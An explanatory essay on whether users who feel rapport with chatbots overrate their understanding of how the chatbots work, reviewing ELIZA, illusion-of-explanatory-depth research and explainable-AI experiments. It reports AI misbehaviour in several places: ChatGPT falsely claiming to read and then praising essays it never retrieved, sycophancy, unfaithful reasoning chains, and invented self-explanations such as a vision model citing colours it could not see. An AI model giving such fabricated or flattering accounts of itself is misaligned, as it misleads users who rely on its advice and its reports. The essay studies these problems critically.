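# Rapport with chatbots and the illusion of understanding how they work

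## What is meant by rapport with a chatbot, and by understanding how it works?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others, such as Replika, serve mainly as companions. Some people talk with a chatbot almost every day for months and grow fond of it, and some of them come to feel that they know how it works. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these users understand less than they think, and whether feeling this way makes them less careful with the advice they get.

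In an invented case, Tomas has talked with the same chatbot most evenings since the spring, about work, his father's illness and what to cook. In October he gets a job offer in another city and asks whether to take it. The chatbot advises him to turn it down, and he asks why. It gives a fluent, personal answer that mentions his Sunday visits to his father and how worn out he was after his last move. It also describes weighing these against the salary and finding that the visits mattered most. A friend who knew him well might have given the same answer. Tomas feels the matter is settled and declines the job.

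Mentioning the Sunday visits may have changed the chatbot's advice. But any stranger who worded the question as gloomily as Tomas did might have got the same advice, and a cheerful wording might have reversed it. Tomas could learn something about why he got that advice by asking again in a fresh conversation and leaving out the visits, but this doesn't occur to him because he thinks he already knows.

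Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss a similar real exchange in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". It then praised essays that it had never retrieved. Guinzburg caught the falsehood because she knew her own work, and the lines ChatGPT quoted were not in it. Tomas has no such text to check the answer against, because the account he got is about what happened inside the program.

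### Rapport, warmth and anthropomorphism

Rapport with a chatbot is a user's sense of a warm, responsive and continuing connection with it. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. In the questionnaire from *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), users rate how comfortable they felt with a virtual agent, whether they feel a bond with it, and whether it "has a personal interest in me". *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025) treats rapport as the user's social relationship with the system. In its English conversation tasks, human tutors scored higher on rapport than an AI agent did. Scales like these often borrow from research on human relationships. To avoid this, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed the inventory in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* from interviews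 with 52 emotionally engaged users, then tested it on 673 Chinese users.

Comfort and a felt bond describe how the user feels, but a user who agrees that the agent takes a personal interest is already expressing a belief about the agent, one that attributes a rather human-like quality to it. If a study measures rapport this way and finds that it is associated with seeing the agent as human-like, it has to some extent measured the same belief twice.

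Warmth is friendliness and care in a chatbot's manner, as distinct from its competence. It is a quality of the chatbot, so a first-time user can talk to a very warm chatbot without having any rapport with it yet. Because a chatbot's manner only affects people who notice it, researchers tend to measure *perceived* warmth. *UX Research on Conversational Human-AI Interaction* (2022), a literature review, defines this as how far users feel that the agent is good-natured and warm.

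A survey of heavy users suggests that feeling closer to a chatbot does not always go with greater confidence in its competence. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who had used either Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week over at least a month. Replika users reported far more trust based on a relationship (an average of 5.72, against 4.03 for ChatGPT users), but trust in the chatbot's performance was nearly the same in both groups (4.54 and 4.49). Because the groups were different people who had chosen different products, the comparison cannot show how growing closer to a chatbot changes any one user, but it does give a reason to measure liking and confidence separately.

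Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings, intentions or ways of thinking to something that is not human. People can attribute some of these without the others. Manoli and colleagues interviewed some users who had formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Tomas might likewise be quite sure that the chatbot feels nothing and still suppose that it weighed his Sundays against the salary much as he would have. That supposition matters more to whether he understands how the chatbot works than any belief about its feelings.

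### Three things people mean by "I understand it"

A person who says they understand a chatbot may mean that they know how to use it. Tomas has learned to give the background first and to ask for a short answer when he wants one. This is a real skill, and he could have it without any idea of how the chatbot turns his message into a reply.

They may mean that they have behavioural understanding, which is the ability to predict what a system will do, regardless of how much they know about its internal steps. Tomas would have some of this understanding if he could tell in advance that the advice would flip when he sounded keen on the job, or that it would stay the same if he reworded his question.

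They may instead mean that they know what produces the answers. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal steps that lead to an output. Nobody has this in full for a large modern chatbot, including its engineers, so it is fairer to expect Tomas to have a roughly correct outline, good enough to tell credible explanations of the advice from those that merely sound nice.

Knowing how a chatbot is built and being able to predict what it will say are separate abilities. A student who can draw the network's architecture may be bad at guessing what it will say about a job offer, while a daily user with a mistaken theory of its inner life may guess fairly well. Both would be relying on a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why. Saying "I understand it" doesn't specify which ability is meant, so people who are good at one thing can take that as evidence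 that they are good at another. Tomas uses the chatbot with ease, which may be part of why he believes he knows the reason for its advice.

Researchers therefore need to measure both rated understanding, which is how well people say they understand a system, and tested understanding, which is how well they do when asked to explain it or predict its outputs. Psychologists have found a gap between the two for much simpler objects. People tend to think they can explain a thing in more detail than they can, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth.

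### How a chatbot produces a reply

The core of a modern chatbot is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all the probability falls on "Madrid" after "The capital of Spain is", but it spreads over many tokens after "I think you should". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

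The network gets its numbers from training. Engineers have it predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. To predict so much text well, the network has to learn grammar, many facts, and how people argue, console and give reasons. How people give reasons matters in Tomas's case because human writing is full of people explaining why they gave a piece of advice.

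At this stage the network only continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Further training gives it a manner and a character. Engineers train it on sample conversations in the style they want. They also have people compare alternative replies, build a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and adjust the network towards replies that score well. Much of the patience and good humour that users respond to comes from this training, as does the habit of writing "I". The training also produces a known fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency of chatbot replies to fit what the user already thinks or wants. Stone and Stojnić describe it as a natural side effect. Non-expert raters often prefer a reply that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user.

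Recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. Developers encourage this by rewarding chains that lead to correct results on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The chain works like scratch paper because each token in it becomes part of the input for later tokens, which helps a great deal on hard problems. Users often see only a summary of the chain, or none of it. The chain may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the process that produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of thought.

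The months of shared history reach the network as text. Talking to a chatbot does not ordinarily change the numbers in its network. The product stores notes or past conversations and adds some of them to the input with the new message, which is how the Sunday visits could turn up in October. When Tomas asked why, the same procedure ran on a text that now ended with his question. A plausible, personal reason is a very likely continuation of such a text, whether or not it is the real reason.

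### ELIZA

The first record of people treating a simple program as a partner who understood them dates from the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first program designed explicitly to interact with humans. Its best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

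In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out the program's whole method. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. One rule attached to that keyword splits the sentence into parts, and a second puts some of those parts into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", the first rule finds "you" followed later by "me" and extracts the words between them. The second uses those words to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would do the same with any verb. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content, such as a request to go on, or reuses something from earlier. The largest keyword dictionary tried at the time had about fifty entries.

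Even so, some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum attributed this mostly to what users themselves assume. If a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a purpose, not that he has never heard of boats. This assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and the speaker defends that sense by crediting the partner with "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, stresses that this is normal, since people constantly interpret whatever they meet and could not hold a conversation otherwise. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the result the ELIZA effect, in which users credit a system that converses in natural language with far more complicated processes than it has.

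Weizenbaum's account is weak evidence because he reported impressions and measured nothing. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret machines, and describes a recently uncovered outline of experiments on understanding and misunderstanding, which Weizenbaum never carried out. Weizenbaum also did not report asking users how well they thought they understood the program. He did suggest that people first feel understood and then attribute matching reasoning to the machine.

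ELIZA ran on a shared university computer, whereas OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. It is harder to establish how many of them feel anything like rapport, but there are good figures for young people. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, those with an AI companion were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as high or low in quality, so deep attachment is probably much rarer than the 33% suggests. Asking for advice is common, and not only with products built for work. When users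 in Manoli and colleagues' survey ranked sixteen possible roles for their chatbot, "advisor" came near the top for both ChatGPT and Replika.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The worry about users like Tomas is a chain of three claims:

1. Rapport encourages a human-like mental model of the chatbot.
2. That model raises rated understanding above tested understanding.
3. The surplus confidence reduces checking.

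Each could be false even if the others are true. Rapport might not change people's mental models, or long, friendly use might lead people to see a chatbot as less human-like as they notice more of its oddities. Causation might also run the other way, if people who already think of chatbots as human-like are the ones who grow close to them.

Thinking of a chatbot as human-like might raise tested understanding as well as rated understanding, leaving little gap between the two. A chatbot learns from human writing and is then trained to behave like a helpful character, so a person who predicts its behaviour by asking what a helpful human would say may often be right. This approach would probably work worst for questions about mechanism and for behaviour with no good human parallel, such as advice that reverses when the wording of a question changes.

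People might check a chatbot less because they like it or because checking is tedious, whatever they believe about how it works. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it, also occurs with machines that nobody is fond of. A finding that people who feel close to a chatbot check it less would therefore not prove that rapport reduces checking by giving them misplaced confidence about how the chatbot works. To support that explanation, a study would have to measure this confidence and show that it accounts for at least part of the drop in checking.

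The hypothesis concerns people's belief that they understand how a chatbot works. Weizenbaum used the phrase "illusion of understanding" for a different belief, the impression that the machine understands the user. Whether today's chatbots do understand their users has long been disputed, but the hypothesis does not depend on the answer. Even if the chatbot understood Tomas very well, better than his friends do, he could still be wrong about what produced its advice, just as people misjudge the motives of friends who know them very well.

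The other claim is that chatbots lead people to overrate their knowledge of the *topic* discussed. Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about pensions may wrongly come to believe they understand pensions. A search engine or a good lecturer could cause the same mistake. Tomas's mistake, if he has made one, is about the chatbot itself. He may know everything relevant about the job, the city and his father's health without knowing why the chatbot answered no.

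## How do psychologists detect an illusion of understanding?

We can't tell whether Tomas understands his chatbot just from his saying that he does. Psychologists had the same problem when studying how well people understand zips, locks and toilets. Many now use a version of a procedure that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, published in 2002 in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. In outline, people rate how well they understand a thing, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again.

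### The 2002 procedure

Participants first learned what the ratings meant on a scale from 1 to 7, through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, used instructions based on the original ones, in which the example is a crossbow. Participants see illustrated explanations of the crossbow that would deserve a 1, a 4 and a 7. Without such training, two people could mean quite different things by a 5.

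Gaviria and Corredor (2024) recount in *Understanding, fast and shallow* that participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as can openers and zips. Next, they had to write an explanation for four of these items. This is a demanding request, as Wilson asks people to state how each step causes the next "in one continuous chain from start to finish". After writing each explanation, participants rated their understanding of the item again.

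People then answered a diagnostic question, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. For a flush toilet, the question might be whether quickly tipping a bucket of water into the bowl will flush it without anyone touching the handle. It will, because the sudden rush of water empties the bowl. Someone who thinks the handle opens a trapdoor under the bowl would probably say no.

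Finally, participants read an expert's account of the mechanism and gave another rating. The later steps matter because people can't notice every gap in their own explanations. Someone who has never heard of the siphon in a toilet won't notice that their explanation leaves it out.

### How far the ratings fall

Rozenblit and Keil's first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, whose ratings fell after they tried to explain. The paper reported eleven more studies. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation from two of them, which put the average drop at 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread of the ratings. In an earlier experiment from Wilson's laboratory, 51 people explained five devices. Ratings fell significantly for four of the devices, and the drops ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition. Körner, Schütz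 and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 participants in total.

Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's (2011) summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the drop was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures. Psychologists therefore treat the illusion as more specific than overconfidence, because a generally overconfident person should also overrate their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures.

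The contrast with stories is now in some doubt. In six experiments for a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) found that ratings did fall for familiar film plots but again held steady for common procedures.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion, one of which is that people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Most people can trace how the pedals turn the back wheel when a bicycle is in front of them. Since the bicycle is there whenever they wonder about it, they never find out how little of this they remember. If they are asked to draw one from memory, they may run the chain around both wheels. The 2002 studies partly support this idea, since the illusion was most robust for things whose working parts people can see.

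People also mistake knowing a part's name and job for knowing how it works. Someone who knows that a fridge's compressor keeps the food cold can feel that they understand the fridge, even if they have no idea how squeezing a gas could move heat out of a box.

A third difficulty is that explanations have no clear end point. People know at once whether they can name the capital of Peru, but an explanation of how a zip works could stop at "the slider pushes the teeth together", or go on to the shape of the teeth, or to why they don't come apart when someone pulls sideways. Because a short explanation seems as finished as a long one, speakers have no sign that they have stopped early.

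Finally, people get little practice in explaining how things work. Most people recount their day or give directions fairly often and discover what they have forgotten when a listener looks puzzled, but hardly anyone has had to explain how a door lock works to a sceptical listener.

The last two causes fit the contrast with other knowledge, since recalling a fact has a clear end and people who cook pasta soon learn whether they know how. But the four causes do not explain every case. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A lack of practice does not easily explain this. The graduates may have been judging what someone with their degree *ought* to know.

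Other researchers explain the illusion by people's access to what others know. Wilson describes an experiment in which participants read about invented phenomena and claimed to understand them better when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to obtain. On this view, people fail to separate what they know from what they could look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) applies the same idea to answers that people can easily get from search engines or AI. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overrate their understanding more on topics they think they should know about. However, in their 2024 study of 255 students, who were tested on events in their country's history, the social desirability of a topic had no direct effect. So psychologists have identified several plausible causes but don't agree on how much each contributes.

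### "How does it work?" and "How do I use it?"

The question "How does this work?" can cause a confusion similar to the one between a label and a mechanism. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to hold down, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) uses this example to argue that people asked how a thing works may instead answer an easier question, whether they know how to use it. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. The paper's main result is that people rate their understanding lower when the question makes clear that it is about mechanism.

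This finding complicates the 2002 procedure. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz object that people may misread what the first rating asks about. Suppose a participant gives a zip a 6 because they have used zips all their life, then has to write out a causal chain, and then gives it a 3. They may have discovered a gap in their knowledge, or they may have only then understood the question and would have given a 3 at the start if they had understood it.

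The crossbow training should reduce such misreading because it shows people that a 7 requires a detailed causal account. More recent experiments also stated this requirement in the instructions for both ratings, and the ratings still fell, as described below, so misreading seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. The objection has little force outside the laboratory, where nobody trains people on a scale before they decide whether they understand something. A person who confuses finding something easy to use with knowing how it works has made a real mistake, and may act on it.

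### Two measures of the illusion

The procedure measures both how far a person's rating falls after explaining and how far the rating exceeds what the person can show in a test. For example, a hypothetical participant, Tomas, rates his understanding of a flush toilet at 5. He writes that the handle lets water out of the tank, the water washes the bowl, and the tank refills. While writing, he realises that he doesn't know what stops the tank from overflowing, so he lowers his rating to 3. Two markers who have not seen his ratings grade his explanation on the same scale and agree on a 2.

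Tomas's rating dropped by 2 points. His first rating was 3 points above his mark, and his second is still 1 point too high, perhaps because he never noticed that he had also left out how the bowl empties. Two other participants, Ines and Paul, explain the same toilet:

| | First rating | Second rating | Mark for the explanation | Drop in rating | First rating minus mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
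| Tomas | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ines | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Paul | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Ines once repaired her own toilet and explains very well how it works. While writing her explanation, she realizes she can't recall the name of a valve, and she rates her understanding lower than she needs to. Paul writes much the same explanation as Tomas but is quite happy with it, so his rating doesn't drop. A researcher who looked only at the drop would conclude that Ines had an illusion and Paul had none, when the reverse is true. A drop in rated understanding shows that a person has changed their mind about what they know, but a researcher has to test them to show that they were ignorant.

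Tests can also underestimate people's understanding. Some people understand more than they can put into writing, and a strict marker can make an accurate self-rating look like an illusion. Diagnostic questions help people who struggle to write explanations because a short answer is enough, and so do tasks in which people predict what a device will do.

Chance also distorts the comparison between ratings and tests. The lowest scorers on any test include some people who were unlucky with the questions, and their ratings will look too high even if they judged themselves accurately. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* acknowledges that regression to the mean explains some of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their skills,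 though researchers dispute how much.

### What else could lower the ratings

Wilson also discusses regression to the mean as a possible explanation for the drop in ratings. If someone's first rating for a zip was unusually high by chance, their next one will probably be lower. But a rating that was low by chance should rise for the same reason. Regression alone therefore can't lower the average across a set of items, unless the researchers chose those items because people had rated them highly.

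Wilson also had 133 students explain six devices and come back about a week later. Their ratings for those devices had risen slightly by then but were still well below their starting level. Wilson takes this as evidence against regression, because the ratings would have returned to their old level if the drop had been only an estimation error. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group that came back without having explained anything. People often give higher answers the first time they fill in a questionnaire about themselves than they do later, even if nothing has happened in between.

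Ratings may also drop because of compliance. When an experimenter asks the same question twice, participants may take it as a hint that their first answer was too high and lower it to be polite or to look sensible. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post about the 2002 paper, quotes a finding that the drop became smaller but did not disappear when Rozenblit and Keil warned people in advance that they would have to explain the items. The steady ratings for procedures also suggest that compliance is not the full explanation, since a polite participant could just as easily have lowered their rating for cooking pasta.

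Neither result shows how much of the drop comes from giving a second rating. To measure this, researchers need a group who rate their understanding twice without explaining anything in between.

### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included such a group in two of its three experiments. In all three, participants recruited online rated six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, some participants copied out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The researchers also told everyone in these two experiments, before both ratings, to consider how well they could state each causal step. The items in the first two experiments were all devices. Those in the third were two devices, snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal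 immigration.

The researchers expected people who failed to explain how a zip works to doubt their knowledge of zips, but were less sure that they would also doubt their knowledge of snow. The table gives the average fall in ratings, in points on the 7-point scale, calculated from the averages that Meyers and colleagues report.

| Experiment | The item people explained | The items they did not explain | All items, for people who copied text |
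|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell at least as much for things people had not explained as for the thing they had. They also fell among people who had only copied text. In the second experiment, that fall was roughly half as large as the fall among explainers. In the third, the fall for the explained item was barely larger than the fall after copying. Meyers and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between explained and unexplained items, because the pattern varied between devices. More people also seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups than the copying groups. Those who stayed may have been more reflective, though the effects were smaller in the experiment that lost more people.

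Participants gave all their second ratings on one page, which may be a flaw because it invited them to compare the items. Wilson avoided this by having 69 students re-rate devices one at a time, after training on the crossbow scale. The students explained six of the twelve devices. Judging from the averages Wilson gives, ratings fell by about half a point for the explained devices and about nine-tenths of a point for the others. So the drop for unexplained devices is not just a product of the page layout. The effect also seems to last, since Wilson's other students returned after a week and gave low ratings even to devices that were new to the study, although those devices may simply have been harder to understand.

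The usual account, in which writing an explanation reveals gaps in a person's knowledge, does not easily explain these findings. Trying to explain a zip teaches a person nothing about snow. If they then lower their rating for snow, the new rating may well be more accurate, but it comes from a general loss of confidence, not from finding a gap in their knowledge of snow. The same loss of confidence could explain much of the drop in their rating for the zip.

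If ratings fall because explaining exposes gaps in understanding, rather than because people lose confidence in general, people who explain badly should lower their ratings more than people who explain well. In Wilson's first experiment, research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, and ratings fell further when there were fewer links. The quality of the explanations did not predict how far ratings fell for the unexplained devices, as one would expect if those ratings fell because of a general loss of confidence. The evidence was weaker in Wilson's second experiment. The number of links predicted the fall in a simpler analysis, but not in a better-fitting one that let the effect of each measure differ from person to person. People's own judgments of how complete their explanations were predicted the fall in both analyses. People may therefore be responding to a feeling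 of having explained badly, which is only a rough guide to how badly they did.

Meyers's thesis found a similar result by having ChatGPT grade the explanations. Ratings tended to fall most among people who had most overrated themselves relative to the quality of their explanations, and again only for the items they explained. Some of this correlation may arise because the fall and the overrating are both calculated from the first rating, so a first rating that was too high by accident would increase both.

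Meyers concludes that failing to explain something shows people gaps in what they know about it and also, for a while, makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. This account fits the evidence better than either effect alone, but it may be incomplete. When Meyers added common procedures to the list of items, participants showed no illusion, perhaps because knowing a few things very well kept up their general confidence.

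Despite these objections, people do overrate how well they can explain devices and similar mechanisms, and trying to explain one usually lowers their ratings more than rating it again does. But the drop is smaller than the early experiments suggested once researchers subtract the drop that occurs without any explaining, and much of it has little to do with what was explained. If Tomas tried to write down how his chatbot arrived at its advice and then felt less sure that he understood it, he might have felt equally unsure about the chatbot after explaining how a zip works. To find out whether he had been wrong about the chatbot, someone would have to compare his account with what the program does, or ask him to predict its next answer.

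## Do people overestimate how well they understand AI systems?

Prediction is the easier to mark of the two ways to check Tomas's understanding, because a researcher only has to run the program and see whether he was right. Researchers were already asking people to predict what AI systems would do before ChatGPT came out. One early study is a useful baseline because nobody could talk to the system it used, so people's mistakes about it did not come from fondness.

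### A loan predictor that explains each case

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to play a private lender on a website where strangers request loans. Each request came with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The estimates came from a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. A single tree is easy to follow, but this program used a hundred, which is too many for anyone to keep track of.

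The screen also showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the estimate. Starting from the average risk of 32%, each fact raised or lowered the figure, and together these changes gave the borrower's exact estimate. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered it by seven percentage points. Researchers call these contributions Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly. But the same fact can matter a lot for one borrower and very little for another, depending on the other facts, so anyone who wants to know how the program works in general has to piece it together from many cases.

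The online version had 107 participants, nearly all graduates. They first studied sixteen requests with only the program's estimates, then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes. They could call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see the program's estimate. Next they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the program worked, predicted its output for eight cases, and saw how they had done. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant knowing which facts the program used, a 4 meant knowing which of them mattered more, and a 7 meant knowing how much each mattered and how they affected one another. Another 40 people from a university mailing list went through the same steps, except the first, on a video call with a researcher.

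| Average rating after ... | Online group | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 | (skipped) |
| exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| predicting eight cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| seeing their own results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants predicted an average of 2.66 of the eight cases correctly, and the supervised participants did a little better, with 2.85. Guessing would have given them 1.86, since six cases involved choosing one of five bands of risk and the other two involved picking the riskiest or the safest of three borrowers. So people had learned a little about the program. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanations.

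Writing an explanation is supposed to expose the illusion of understanding, but it significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group. That group spent almost eleven minutes writing, compared with less than seven for the online group, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants relied on quick impressions and did not notice the gaps in their understanding until they saw their marks. Someone using a chatbot at home is probably more like the online participants, but never receives a mark that could reveal those gaps.

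Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments illustrate some of the misunderstandings. One decided that credit history alone determined the risk, then looked at more cases and found a borrower who didn't fit the rule. Some remembered a striking case, such as a self-employed rural borrower with a high risk, but missed that another fact had contributed to the risk. Others assumed that each extra dependant must change the risk in the same direction. When they found cases where it didn't, they concluded that the AI was illogical.

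The study has two weaknesses as evidence for an illusion. No group spent the extra minutes with the estimates alone, so the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 might have come from spending longer with the program and not from the explanations. The test scores are also hard to compare with the ratings. Someone who correctly ranked the facts by importance would deserve a 4 but could still choose the wrong risk band in most cases. A score of 2.66 out of 8 therefore does not prove that a rating of 4.75 was too high by any definite amount.

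Still, 72% of the online participants rated their understanding lower at the end than they had after exploring the explanations. The size of this final drop depended on how many cases they had got right, which a general loss of confidence would not easily explain. After seeing the correct answers, these participants judged for themselves that they had been overconfident.

### Explanations in plain sentences

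In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested systems that resemble a chatbot more closely than shaded table cells do. They answer a question about a picture and give a reason in an ordinary sentence, but the user cannot reply.

The researchers secretly removed the colour from half of the pictures before giving them to the systems, but all 160 participants saw every picture in full colour. Half of the participants read only the systems' answers, and the other half also read the systems' reasons. For the grey pictures, the researchers kept only questions that a system had answered correctly in colour but got wrong in grey, so they could be fairly sure that the missing colour had caused the error.

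In one of these cases, the system had to say which season a picture showed. It answered "summer" when the picture was in colour but "fall" when the colour was removed. It explained the second answer by saying that "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it could not have seen any green. The systems seem to have filled in likely colours from the context, such as green for trees.

Participants who read the system's reasons rated it higher than those who saw only its wrong answers, although Sieker and colleagues had expected the reasons to expose the fault. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the system recognised colours correctly. Average ratings ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without the reasons and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Ratings for recognising shapes and materials, understanding the scene and overall competence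 were also higher with the reasons.

The higher ratings for shapes might have been fairer, because a system that cannot see colour may still recognise a cube. Only the higher rating for colour was clearly less accurate, and that change was modest, since the ratings stayed in the lower half of the scale. The participants could see that the answers were wrong, and a plausible reason only made them judge the system less harshly. Tomas, by contrast, saw no obviously wrong answer to put him on his guard when his chatbot advised him about the job.

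The participants judged what the systems could do, which is only part of understanding how they work. The systems were small research models, and Sieker and colleagues deliberately left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Still, their experiment shows that an explanation can mislead by mentioning details the system never had access to. A reader who accepts "the trees are green" as the reason for the answer also comes to believe that the system can see green.

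### Explanations in conversation

If a written reason makes a system seem more capable, a conversation about its reasons might do so even more. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested several ways of delivering explanations, again using loan decisions (XAI is short for explainable AI). Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications alone, then saw an AI's advice on each and could change their mind. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right in seven and wrong in three.

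One group got the advice without any explanation. A second group had a dashboard that let them click through five kinds of explanation, such as which facts had counted most or what small change would have reversed the advice. Two groups got the same explanations from a simple chatbot with menus of ready-made questions. One version of this chatbot also steered people towards the facts they had used to make their own first decision. The last group could type whatever they liked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. This chatbot fetched the explanations and put them into fluent prose.

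To find out whether people followed the AI's advice too readily, the researchers calculated how often participants kept a correct first decision when the AI's advice was wrong. Suppose Ines correctly rejects an applicant, the AI recommends approval, and she keeps her decision. In another case, she correctly approves a loan, the AI recommends rejection, and she changes her decision. Her score is one out of two, or 0.5. Her other eight cases do not count, because in those the AI was right or her first decision had the same mistake as the AI's advice.

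| How people got explanations | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.57 | 74% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 86% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with menus | 0.23 | 89% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot with menus and steering | 0.26 | 85% | 45 minutes |
| Chatbot run by GPT-4 | 0.11 | 89% | 62 minutes |

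People without explanations kept their correct decisions significantly more often than any other group, and people with the dashboard did so more often than those with the GPT-4 chatbot. The differences between the three chatbots were not significant. Each person's score is based on three decisions at most, so it is weak evidence about that individual, but each average comes from about sixty people.

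None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate overall, but they made people defer to the AI more readily, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

The GPT-4 group also scored lowest on the test of understanding among the groups that saw explanations. The researchers asked participants to name the three facts that mattered most to their own decision in each case, then compared their choices with the AI's ranking. Someone who knew exactly what the AI had relied on, but thought it foolish, would have scored badly, so the score partly measures agreement with the AI's reasons. Even so, the result is odd, because the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI's decisions as often as any other group did, but for reasons that least resembled the AI's.

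According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can lead to "a better understanding of the AI system". But in the main analysis, which did not include the GPT-4 group, people who used the chatbots with menus did not rate their understanding significantly higher than people who used the dashboard, and the researchers concluded that their hypothesis had no support. On a related scale of how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, the GPT-4 group gave slightly lower ratings than the other groups with explanations, but this difference was not significant either.

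This makes it hard to accept the explanation that He and colleagues favour. They think that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which made them rely on the AI too much, and that fluent conversation made it worse. If so, the GPT-4 group should have felt that they understood the AI at least as well as everyone else did. Their ratings might still have been too high considering how little they had learned, but He and colleagues did not measure rated and tested understanding on a common scale, or ask participants to explain the AI and then rate themselves again. They inferred the illusion from people's over-reliance.

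A further analysis gives only limited support for the illusion. People who felt that the explanations had taught them which facts mattered were less likely to stick to a correct decision (a correlation of −0.29), and this feeling was unrelated to how accurate their final decisions were. This is what one would expect from misplaced confidence. But the correlation was about as strong (−0.30) for people with better *tested* understanding, and an illusion cannot explain their behavior. Perhaps they shared the AI's view of which facts mattered, and so found its advice convincing even when it was wrong.

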